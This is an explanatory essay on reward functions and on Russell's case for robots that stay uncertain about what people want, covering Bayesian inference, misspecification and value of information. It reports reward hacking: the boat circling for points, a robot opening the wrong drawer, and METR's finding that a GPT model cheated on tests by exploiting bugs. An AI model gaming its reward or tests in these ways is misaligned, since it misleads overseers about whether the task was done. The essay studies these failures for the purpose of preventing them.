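# Should a collaborative robot optimise the reward it is given, or stay uncertain about what people want?

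## Reward functions, and the argument against taking them as given

A reward function assigns a number to each situation a robot can be in, or to each action it can take. Engineers use one to state a task, then program or train the robot to make the total of these numbers as large as possible over time. Fields outside robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) use much the same approach. Control engineers minimise costs, and economists maximise utility.

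Collaborative robots work around people, handing over tools or clearing a table. Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan of the University of California, Berkeley, and their collaborator Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue against taking such a robot's reward function as given, because what a designer writes down is at best evidence about what the people in the room want. In their view, the robot should treat what those people want as unknown, learn about it from what they say and do, and try to achieve it.

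### A robot that carries coffee

A household robot, an arm on wheels, might have the job of carrying a mug of coffee from the counter to the table. The *state* is everything about the present that affects what happens next, such as where the arm is, how full the mug is, and who is standing in the way. An *action* is a small movement of the wheels and joints. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. The *reward function*, which Russell writes as R(s, a, s′) in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, gives the immediate reward for getting from state s to state s′ by taking action a.

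Grippers slip, so the same policy does not always end the same way, and the robot has to go by averages. The best policy π is the one with the highest *expected* sum of rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. It hardly matters on a trip of a few seconds, so we can set it to 1.

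Suppose the designer awards 10 points for a mug on the table and takes off 1 point per second. If the robot hurries, it takes three seconds and breaks the mug one time in ten. If it goes carefully, it takes five seconds and breaks the mug one time in a hundred. Hurrying earns an average of 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 points and going carefully earns 0.99 × 10 − 5 = 4.9, so the robot hurries. If the designer also takes off 20 points for a broken mug, the average for hurrying falls to 4 and the average for going carefully falls to 4.7. The robot then slows down because of the new penalty, although its skill hasn't changed.

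Real rewards look much like this. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a standard simulated walking task whose reward combines points for staying upright and moving forward with a penalty for effort. For a robot arm, the reward may combine the distance to the target with a success condition. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bowl resting on the plate with the gripper open. Designers find the right numbers mostly by trial and error. They propose a reward, train a policy on it, watch what the robot does, revise the reward and repeat. Language models now often write the drafts. In the systems that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares, the draft is usually a short Python function, most of these functions are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights.

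Researchers are also moving away from writing a separate rule for each task. Liang and colleagues catalogue 114 methods in which a trained model uses evidence such as camera images to judge how well the robot is doing at whatever task its instructions describe. Getting the reward from a model need not change how the robot uses it. A robot trained against a frozen evaluator still treats the evaluator's score as the definition of its task.

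### Where the doubt came from

Russell calls this arrangement, in which people supply the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it, the *standard model*. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* traces it to Aristotle's remark that people deliberate about means and take the end as settled. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell describes the model as increasingly successful, but expects it to become untenable in real-world use because people can rarely specify their objectives completely and correctly.

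The *stated reward* is the function a designer writes down. The *true reward* is the function that would capture what the person wants, whether or not anyone could write it down. A *fixed-reward robot* treats the stated reward as the definition of its task, so it does not account for any difference between the two.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised this worry in the journal *Science* decades ago. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described checkers programs that could outplay their own programmer after ten to twenty hours of practice. He also imagined a bottle factory set to maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener warned that when a machine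 acts so fast and so irrevocably that nobody can step in once it has started, people must make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Russell quotes the part of this sentence about being unable to interfere but leaves out the reason, which is speed. That reason matters because a slow arm with its owner standing beside it is not obviously the kind of machine Wiener had in mind.

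Russell's own proposal dates from 2014, when, according to Maggie Jackson in Skeptic (2024), the idea came to him on the Paris Metro. It has three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and what it learns about them ultimately comes from human behaviour. A robot built this way that watches its owner make coffee every morning should learn to help with the coffee without treating coffee as a good in itself. Russell concedes that if people could write their objectives down completely and correctly, the standard model would be a special case of his. He also concedes that his alternative is unfinished. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) said that machines of this kind were still some distance from replacing the commercial chatbots of the day.

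Dragan reached the same conclusion through her work in robotics. In a talk, *Optimized Misalignment* (2023), she recalled that when she began, nobody worried about objectives because the robots didn't work. The instruction was obvious, such as to pick up an object without hitting anything, and the robot would fail at it. So the field carried on as if the "reward function falls from the sky". Then DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol, and it became clear that machines were getting good at optimising whatever people gave them. Dragan still uses a reward function, but she now places it in the person's head, where the robot can never observe it directly. The summary of another of her talks, *AI Agents That Do What We Want* (2023), describes the objective as a hidden part of the state. The objective is real and relevant to the job, and the robot can infer it from clues.

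Jackson describes two clips from Dragan's laboratory that show this contrast. In both, a robot arm carries a mug high above a table, and a student who doesn't want the mug to break pushes the arm down. In the first clip, the robot treats the push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way under his hand and springs back to its old height as soon as he lets go. In the second, the robot treats the push as information about the reward, so after a single push the arm finishes the trip a few inches above the table.

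### How a choice becomes evidence

A robot with *objective uncertainty* holds a probability distribution over possible true rewards, called its *belief*, instead of a single reward. Suppose the coffee robot considers just two candidates, a "speed" reward and a "breakage" reward. A broken mug means a lost delivery under both, but the "breakage" reward also deducts 20 points. The robot starts at 50% on each. Its owner, who knows from experience how likely spills are, watches both ways of carrying the mug and picks the careful one.

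Bayes' rule gives the new belief. For a candidate reward r and an observed choice c,

$$P(r \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(c \mid r')\,P(r')}$$

Each candidate's new probability is its old probability multiplied by how likely the choice would be if that candidate were correct, rescaled so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

The awkward term is P(c | r), the chance that a person with reward r would make choice c. It calls for a *human model*, an assumption about how people's words and actions depend on what they want. One could assume that people always choose what is best for them, but then a single slip of the tongue would rule out the correct reward for good. The usual assumption is milder. People are *noisily rational*: they choose better options more often than worse ones, with a probability that rises exponentially in the option's value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020),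 in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it, in the simple case, as

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

Here C is the set of options the person had, and r(c) is the reward of the robot behaviour that option c stands for. β measures how reliable the person is. At β = 0 their choices are random, and as β grows they approach perfect optimisation. With β = 1, the coffee example works out as follows.

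| Candidate reward | Value of hurrying | Value of care | Chance the owner picks care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| Breakage | 4 | 4.7 | 67% |

The owner's choice was more than twice as likely under the breakage reward, so the robot's belief in that reward rises from 50% to 73%. If the owner makes the same choice again, it rises to 88%. These figures depend heavily on β. At β = 5, one choice raises the belief above 99%, while at β = 0 the robot learns nothing from any number of choices.

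How much a choice reveals also depends on what else the person could have done. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot crossing a room with a rug in it, where the reward has separate weights for keeping off the rug, not getting it dirty and reaching the goal. For simplicity, they assume the person always chooses the best option. If the person prefers a path around the rug to a path across it, and both end at the goal, the robot can rule out every reward that favours walking on the rug, but it learns nothing about how much reaching the goal matters. If the person instead demonstrates a whole path, the alternatives are all the other paths they could have taken, including some that stop short of the goal, so the robot can rule out far more rewards. Inferring a reward from behaviour that is assumed to pursue it is called *inverse reinforcement learning*.

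The formula has a long history in psychology and economics as well as AI. Jeon and colleagues give their own derivation: if all we know about people is that their choices come, on average, within some margin of the best, this is the distribution that adds the fewest further assumptions. The margin determines β, and a wider margin gives a lower value. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adapts the formula to people who are still finding out what they like.

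The exact calculation is easy with two candidate rewards but often intractable with a realistic set. Programs then approximate it or keep only the single best-fitting reward. Keeping only one reward takes little computation, but it discards the uncertainty that the method was meant to preserve.

### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case for objective uncertainty runs like this.

1. A reward written in advance usually omits or misweighs things people care about.
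2. Optimising that reward harder makes the omission cost more.
3. A robot that treats the true reward as unknown, and can learn about it, does at least as well by the person's lights as a robot that takes the stated reward as given.
4. What people say and do is usable evidence of what they want.
5. There is something they want that is stable enough to learn and serve.

Premise 1 is about designers, and the coffee robot's missing 20 points are a small instance of it. Designers choose rewards they can compute. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example that a program can calculate an object's distance from its position but needs other evidence to judge cleanliness. Premise 2 explains why this old problem is growing, and why Dragan began to worry about it with AlphaGo rather than with her first clumsy robots.

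Neither premise supports Russell's proposal without the other three. Someone could agree that stated rewards are bad and still think human behaviour is worse evidence, and the remedy would then be to write better rewards. Premise 5 is easy to overlook because the formulas above assume there is a true reward r for the belief to converge on. If people have no settled wants about the matter at hand, the robot will still compute a belief, but there will be no true reward for it to be about. Most of the mathematics concerns premise 3, which is also a weaker claim than it sounds, because "at least as well" allows a tie, and in a tie the cheaper robot is the better choice.

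One argument for a fixed reward is that it makes a robot easier to test. A robot with a fixed reward and a finished policy will treat the same situation the same way next month, so engineers can test it before delivery and expect the results to hold. If the robot keeps revising its idea of the goal, its behaviour may change after testing. A fixed reward is also often a few lines of code that anyone on the team can read. One design system covered in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* checks that a draft reward ranks successful runs above failed ones before any new training starts. Once running, the robot doesn't have to infer what its owner wants, and in many jobs the goal is clear anyway, such as putting a bowl on a plate. When a reward does turn out to be wrong, people can change it. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, made this point against Russell in a 2019 exchange preserved as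 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He argued that competent designers put safeguard terms in the objective and keep a quick way of adding more, much as carmakers fit brakes, and that a machine's objective is far easier to edit than a person's. On this view, a robot that carries the mug too high has a bug in its reward that people should fix.

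## How a stated reward departs from what people want

A stated reward is *misspecified* if it leads to different behaviour from the true reward in some situation the robot meets. A reward can contain a wrong number without being misspecified. The coffee robot's first reward had no penalty for a broken mug. If the owner's true penalty is 20 points, that omission makes the robot hurry when it should take care. If her true penalty is only 10, hurrying is worth 5 points to her and care is worth 4.8, so the robot still does what she wants.

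Whether a reward is misspecified also depends on where the robot goes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. The reward works on every lawn and dirt path she tries. Then the robot reaches lava, which her terrain-recognition software has never encountered. The software outputs a meaningless label, so the reward is arbitrary and the robot may drive into the lava.

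### Omissions and loopholes

The lava is an example of a *side effect*, where the designer leaves something that matters out of the reward and the robot does damage on the way to its goal. In *reward hacking*, the robot raises the designer's measure of the goal without achieving the goal itself. In an example that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take from a textbook Russell co-wrote, a vacuum cleaner earns reward for the dust it collects, so it dumps the dust out and collects it again.

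OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known real case, in which an agent was trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, but not for progress around it. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

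Some cases can be described as either an omission or a bad measure. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, suggest that a cleaning robot told to minimise visible clutter might hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. We could say that the designer forgot to reward putting things where they belong, or that visible clutter was a bad measure of tidiness. The choice matters mainly for deciding whether to add a term to the reward or replace the measure.

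Both problems differ from having the right reward and optimising it badly. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained agents in a small grid world to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. In one version, the agents received a reward only at the goal. That reward was correct, but the agents succeeded just 2.3% of the time, because an agent exploring at random may never reach the goal and so never receive a reward to learn from.

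To tell whether the reward or the training is at fault, one can use the stated reward to score some behaviour that people are happy with. If that behaviour scores higher than the robot's, the robot has learned badly, and better training should help. If the robot's behaviour scores higher, the reward is at fault, and better training will make things worse. The boat's reward fails this test, since circling the lagoon scores higher than finishing the race. The reward for a robot that won't walk may pass it. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) examines rewards that the language model Claude wrote for simulated walking robots. These rewards give little credit for forward speed unless the robot is already upright and well aimed, and they include large penalties for instability. A good walk would presumably score well, but the robot's first unsteady steps earn so little that it may never discover walking.

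### Why nobody writes down the whole reward

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem with contracts. A *complete contingent contract* would set out what a worker receives for every action in every possible state of the world, but in practice people can't write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably didn't mean that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

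Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards are incomplete for much the same reasons that contracts are. Designers can't think of every circumstance, and working out and coding the ones they do think of takes effort. Nobody knows how to turn some of the things people value into a signal a robot can learn from. Designers may also release an incomplete reward on purpose, planning to revise it when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

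Yet incomplete contracts mostly work. Suppose we pay a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in her path. She walks round it, although her contract doesn't mention vases. Law and custom supply the missing term, since she may have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed if she breaks it. A robot with the same reward per box has no such term and knocks the vase over. So the comparison supports premise 1, but it also suggests that an incomplete instruction causes harm when nothing else supplies what it leaves out.

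Writing the missing norms into the robot would also be endless, because norms depend on context. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that nobody cares about the vase if the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need.

The same literature explains why leaving something out of a reward can do more harm when the rest is rewarded more strongly. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they have reason to spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. The economists Holmström and Milgrom therefore argued that a fixed salary may be better. A robot sent to fetch coffee also has two tasks, getting the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. A designer who can measure only the first may do better to reward it less strongly.

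### The cost of optimising an incomplete reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of premise 2 in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes that a person cares about, and the true reward U(s) rises whenever any attribute rises. They represent limited resources as a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Once the robot reaches that limit, it can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The stated reward covers only J of the L attributes, and each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall. The robot keeps changing the world, within the constraint, until the stated reward is as high as possible.

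The first result is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute left out of its reward has fallen to its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could give up a little of an omitted attribute, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one, and score higher.

That might be tolerable, depending on where the floor is. The main theorem needs a further condition, which is that for every level of utility u, the set

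$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

is closed and bounded. Roughly, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or something the person dislikes. Under this condition we can pick any u, however terrible. If an omitted attribute has a low enough floor, a robot that fully optimises the stated reward will bring the person's utility down to u or below. This holds for every choice of which attributes to include and for every optimisation method. If the condition fails, there is at least one incomplete reward that the robot can push to its maximum without this guaranteed loss.

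The proof starts from the state with the highest stated reward among those worth at least u to the person. From there, the robot can still raise the stated reward by trading some of an omitted attribute for more of a rewarded one. A robot that optimises fully will therefore end up in a state worth less than u.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation service, but their formulas also apply to a robot that clears restaurant tables. Suppose the diners care about the robot's speed, how many plates it carries, its care with the crockery and their own comfort. The true reward is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The stated reward includes only speed and plates.

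| Stage | Speed | Plates | Care | Comfort | Stated reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The stated reward rises at every stage. The true reward also rises at first, because the robot started out slow and the diners had comfort to spare, but it then falls and ends below its starting level. Premise 2 therefore needs a qualification, because optimising an incomplete reward harder can help for quite a while and starts to hurt once the things it omits become scarce. A designer who watches only the stated reward cannot tell when that happens.

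The true reward stops falling at 14.1 because care and comfort can't go below zero. The theorem's ruinous conclusion holds only if an omitted attribute can get much worse. A robot can break only a limited number of plates, but it can do far greater harm by injuring a diner's hand. The theorem also assumes that the robot optimises to the end, which a weak arm that runs out of plates to clear never does.

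*Defining and characterizing reward gaming* reaches a related result without any assumption about resources. If a robot may follow any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, then for any two non-constant rewards that rank policies differently, some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. But if the robot has only a finite set of policies to choose from, there are always pairs of different rewards that never conflict in this way. Restricting the policies a robot can follow is therefore one way to make an imperfect reward safe.

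### Recent evidence

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) describes a simulated humanoid that failed almost exactly as the first result of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell predicts. Bora had removed a penalty on twisting the waist, following a configuration designed for a different robot. The waist then turned to its 45-degree limit and stayed there for every step. The logged statistics looked fine, because the twisted robot earned more reward than the corrected version (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (2.8% against 5.3%). This is one researcher's account of one training lineage, so it shows how the failure works but is little evidence of how common it is.

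*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) gives stronger evidence, including tests on a physical arm. The task was to open the middle drawer, and the reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates from camera frames whether the robot has done what the instruction asks. In simulation, training on this reward raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points. It also added 10.9 points to the rate of wrong-drawer failures, in which the arm opened a different drawer and failed at the requested one. Training on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete also raised success, but hardly changed wrong-drawer failures. On the physical arm, the wrong-drawer failure rate was 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer, and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

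Training makes outcomes that score above average more common, and opening the wrong drawer scored well above average. Robometer gave it 0.61, almost as much as the 0.64 for opening the right one. The average over all attempts was only 0.32, because most early failures made little progress and scored low. Opening either drawer therefore became more common. Two standard checks did not reveal the problem, because the success rate was rising and Robometer separated successes from failures well overall, since most failures were the low-progress attempts that are easy to tell from successes.

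Other learned rewards make cruder mistakes. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm using a general vision-language model's judgement of whether the arm had succeeded. The arm's reward kept rising, but it never completed the task. In *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robot data, gave full marks to a run that ended with a toy monkey held above the towel it should have been placed on.

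Rewards that language models write as code often fail too. Wang and colleagues found that the models repeatedly gave the agent too many points for intermediate steps and misunderstood what the program's variables mean. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) reports that the average candidate reward fails, so designers need many runs to find a good one.

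Outside robotics, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on software tasks by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed strategies. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust, and it notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The figures also come from test scores, which may differ from the rewards used in training. Even so, the result shows a gap between a measure and its purpose, and it suggests that the boat in 2016 was not an isolated case.

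Results from one model can't show that exploitation grows with capability, so Bora cites earlier experiments by Pan and colleagues. In those experiments, more capable agents exploited misspecified rewards more, sometimes after an abrupt change in behaviour. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 firsthand cases of AI systems surprising their developers, but these cases can't show how often such surprises happen.

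### The case for revising the reward

A good deal of this evidence supports LeCun's answer that a bad reward is a bug and people fix bugs. Bora fixed the waist by giving it a target position and rewarding the robot for reaching it. *PhySA* (2026) describes a reward for keeping a humanoid's body at least 1.1 metres up. The developers had reused it on a robot only 0.793 metres tall, which took a penalty at every step, whatever it did. A one-line change scaled the threshold to the robot's height, but the experiment as a whole still found no significant benefit from the method it was testing.

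Luo and colleagues also repaired their reward. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its original place, rendered the images again, and scored the new images with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earned nothing extra. On the physical arm, wrong-drawer failures fell to 10.8%, while the success rate stayed about the same. They also found that they could predict the problem before training by running the starting policy a few hundred times and checking whether the wrong-object failures scored higher than the attempts they compete with. The prediction was correct in all nine of their studies.

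Revision can also fix rewards written by language models. In the key-and-door task, Wang and colleagues let the model revise its reward after short trial runs, and success reached 97.6%. A fairer comparison gave the first draft the same guidance as the revisions. The results were mixed, so the guidance may account for much of the gain. *MAPL* (2026) states that complex robot tasks still require substantial manual tuning.

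The theory also gives some support to revising the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, any gain in a suitably chosen stated reward is a real gain. They concede that this is hard to arrange for a large and unknown set of attributes. Their other remedy is for a person to replace the stated reward at regular intervals, each time rewarding whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement, up to a point, if the robot wastes no resources and doesn't change the world too much between revisions. The limit on change corresponds to Wiener's worry about speed. The person must also know what matters most and remain able to change the reward.

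Another kind of constraint keeps the robot close to familiar behaviour. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) proposes pursuing the stated reward while staying near a reference policy, and reports better results than existing methods. This constraint doesn't fix every bad reward. In the drawer experiments, gentler optimisation only slowed the growth of wrong-drawer failures.

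A robot that puts the same part in the same tray behind a fence meets these conditions about as well as any machine could. It faces few situations, and engineers can test most of them. Nobody is within reach, mistakes show up as misplaced parts, and the line can stop while someone edits the reward. I expect careful testing and a fixed reward to be enough for a job like that.

When a robot works among people, its reward is harder to specify and mistakes in it are harder to detect. More things matter, and they change with who is in the room. One person wants the mug carried low, and another mostly wants the arm to stay out of her way. Many failures don't appear in the logs, because the robot may have no sensor for making someone nervous. If the reward omits someone's safety, the first sign of the mistake may be an injury. Even Luo and colleagues' check covers only kinds of failure that somebody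 has already defined. A simulator that tracks the objects can label the wrong-object failures, but on a physical robot a person has to label them from videos.

The person who notices the problem also often cannot edit the reward. The student in Dragan's clips knew the arm was carrying the mug too high. He could not rewrite its reward function, so he pushed the arm down.

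## What uncertainty about the objective means, and when it changes behaviour

A robot could learn from the student's push only if it had objective uncertainty, meaning that it held a belief over possible rewards instead of a single reward. According to premise 3, such a robot does at least as well by the person's own standards as a fixed-reward robot. That claim holds only under some conditions, which a small example is enough to show.

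An office robot comes to a desk with papers spread across it. There is a 70% chance that the owner wants them filed, in which case filing is worth 10 to her, and a 30% chance that she laid them out on purpose, in which case filing is worth −20. Leaving the papers alone is worth 0 either way.

### What the robot is unsure about

The robot may also be unsure whether the filing cabinet is locked. This is uncertainty about the world, and the robot can resolve it by tugging on the drawer. Physical tests and camera images can't by themselves show whether the owner would be pleased. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell distinguished information about how the world will unfold from information about how to value the possibilities. He said that a pattern of brain activity might reliably predict what someone does next, and we still wouldn't know whether they were looking forward to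 ice cream or had a tic they would rather not have. The robot therefore needs a human model to infer what people want from what they do.

Uncertainty about the objective also differs from randomness in the reward. Suppose the robot has ten such desks to tidy, all belonging to the same owner. If she has one fixed preference, whatever the robot learns at the first desk helps it with the other nine. If her preference were drawn independently at random for each desk, what the robot learned at the first would not help it with the rest. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) assumes a fixed preference. In its model, the reward is drawn at random once, at the start, and only the person sees it.

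The robot still has an aim when it doesn't know which outcome the owner prefers. It can compare plans by how well they are likely to turn out for her. If the chance that she wants the papers filed rises from 70% to 90%, filing becomes a better plan.

### Why the robot shouldn't want coffee

A robot that learns someone's reward could mistakenly adopt it as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot can learn from its owner's morning routine that she wants coffee, but shouldn't come to want coffee itself. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell described a robot that watches someone's routine, then washes its own face and tries to drink coffee. A helpful robot would have the coffee ready by the time the person finished washing.

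The fix is to make the reward depend on who ends up with the coffee. A full mug in the owner's hand scores well, and a full mug in the gripper is useful only if it is on its way to her. The robot then chooses actions that raise *her* reward, and these may look nothing like what it saw her do. For example, if it sees her reading the papers on her desk, it shouldn't copy her.

Hadfield-Menell called this a minor tweak, but it is useful because a robot that serves its owner has no reason to keep making coffee after she gives it up. A robot that had taken on her desire for coffee as its own would still have a reason to make it.

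### When uncertainty makes no difference

Suppose the owner is away and the robot has to decide now, with no way of learning more. The expected value of filing the papers is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, more than the 0 for leaving them, so the robot files them. A fixed-reward robot whose designer assigned 1 to filing and 0 to leaving would also file them, without accounting for what the owner might want.

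This holds for any task, however long. Write b(r) for the probability that r is the true reward, and V<sub>r</sub>(π) for the expected total reward of policy π if it is. The uncertain robot scores each policy by averaging V<sub>r</sub>(π) over its belief. If nothing the robot can observe depends on which reward is true, then the same events are equally likely under every r. We can therefore average the rewards at each step first and add up the steps afterwards:

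$$\sum_r b(r)\,V_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_r b(r)\,r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \,\middle|\, \pi\right] = V_{\bar r}(\pi)$$

Here r̄ is the average reward, Σ b(r) r. The uncertain robot gives every policy the same score as a robot that is certain the reward is r̄, so the two rank policies the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for a robot that has finished its training and works alone, extending a 2007 result by Ramachandran and Amir.

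This favours the fixed-reward side. A robot that maximises expected reward and can't learn any more gains nothing by staying uncertain about the reward, and a robot with one reward takes less computation to run and is easier to test. Hadfield-Menell accepts most of this. He told Filan that, in practice, maximising expected reward won't differ much from optimising the reward the designer wrote.

An uncertain robot can still behave differently from one that optimises the reward it is given, because the average reward may differ from the one the designer wrote. If unwanted filing had a reward of −30, the average reward for filing would be −2, and the uncertain robot would leave the papers. If the designer wrote down only the most likely reward, 10 for filing, the other robot would file them. A designer who knew the probabilities could instead calculate the average in advance and write down −2.

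### Asking first

The proof assumed that nothing the robot observes depends on the true reward. This assumption fails if the robot can ask the owner, because her answer depends on what she wants. Suppose she always answers correctly and the interruption lowers her reward by c.

| Plan | She wants them filed (70%) | She wants them left (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| File at once | 10 | −20 | 1 |
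| Leave them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then do as she says | 10 − c | −c | 7 − c |

Asking is better than filing at once when 7 − c is greater than 1, which means when c is less than 6. The 6 is the *value of information*, which is how much better the robot expects to do if it learns something before it acts. It comes entirely from the 30% of cases in which asking lets the robot avoid a loss of 20.

The fixed-reward robot has no such reason to ask. Filing is worth 1 to it whatever the owner replies, so asking first is worth 1 − c. Its designer could add a rule to ask before touching papers, but would then have to decide in advance when a question is worth asking.

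The general result is that free information never makes the best plan worse in expectation. If m is the answer and a is a plan,

$$\mathbb{E}_m\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[r(a)\mid m]\right] \ge \max_a \mathbb{E}[r(a)]$$

The robot could always ask, ignore the answer, and do what it was going to do anyway. Averaged over all the answers it might hear, this earns the same reward as not asking. Choosing the best plan for each answer can only match or improve on that. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, prove this result for an assistant that is unsure what its user intends. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a short proof for the extreme case in which the robot learns the true reward outright.

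The same reasoning applies to uncertainty about the world. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013), which credits the idea to Howard's 1966 work, uses it for programs that don't yet know what their actions will do. So a robot with a fixed reward may have good reason to check whether the cabinet is locked, but it has no reason to check what its owner wants.

An answer has value only if it might change what the robot does. Suppose filing the papers is worth either 10 or 5 to the owner, and the robot has no idea which. It still has no reason to ask, because it would file them either way. In that case, premise 3 gives a tie.

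The theorem also assumes that asking changes nothing except what the robot knows. If the papers are due at four and the owner is out until five, waiting for her answer removes the option of handing them in on time. The robot must also be able to act on the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that information has no value if a policy stays the same when the belief changes.

The most important condition is that the robot computes the value of asking from its own belief and its own model of the human, either of which could be wrong. Suppose the owner mixes up her piles and answers correctly only 90% of the time. If the robot knows this, asking is worth 5.7 instead of 7, before any penalty for asking. At 60% accuracy, asking is worth 1.8. Below about 54%, the robot would file the papers whatever she said, so her answer is worth nothing.

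But suppose the owner is right 60% of the time and the robot assumes she is always right. It will ask her even when asking subtracts 3 from the value she gets, leaving her with an average of 1.8 − 3 = −1.2. The fixed-reward robot would have given her 1. So premise 3 can fail if the robot's model of the human is inaccurate enough.

### How much asking helps

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a language-model assistant that follows the rule from the desk example: it asks a question only when it expects the benefit of the answer to outweigh the burden of asking. They compared it with a version that asks whatever will reduce its uncertainty most, whether or not the answer matters to the task. In one test, which used ambiguous factual questions and a small language model, their assistant reached its best score, 0.55 out of 1, with 5.6 questions per conversation. The other version asked up to nine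 and stayed below 0.54. The difference in scores is tiny, so the main benefit was that the user had fewer questions to answer.

The gain was larger in a text simulation of household cooking, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. Given examples from other users, the assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The assistant also scored around 6 percentage points higher than one that always asked. In both tests a program played the user, so the results are limited evidence of how real people respond to a robot that keeps asking them questions. The assistant also looks only one question ahead.

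*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) describes a robot with a similar rule. The robot estimates how much each possible question would improve its performance, and asks a person the best one only if the estimated improvement exceeds a threshold.

Asking isn't always the best way to learn. Suppose the owner will notice straight away if the robot files papers she wanted left, and her total loss from putting them back is 2 instead of 20. Filing at once is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4, and asking is better only if the burden of asking is less than 0.6. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users correct the assistant's answers in the factual test, it asked fewer questions, and the total of questions and corrections also fell. This supports part of LeCun's case for fixing mistakes as they appear, since asking first gains little when a mistake is quick to spot and easy to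 undo.

The advantage from learning also lasts only while the robot has something left to learn. Filan suggested to Hadfield-Menell that a robot will eventually have learned everything human behaviour can teach it, and will then go back to acting on a single average reward. Hadfield-Menell replied that this need not happen if preferences drift. He added that people would no longer need to be able to switch the robot off if it had resolved its uncertainty and the designer had set up the inference correctly, but the second condition is hard to meet.

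### Playing safe

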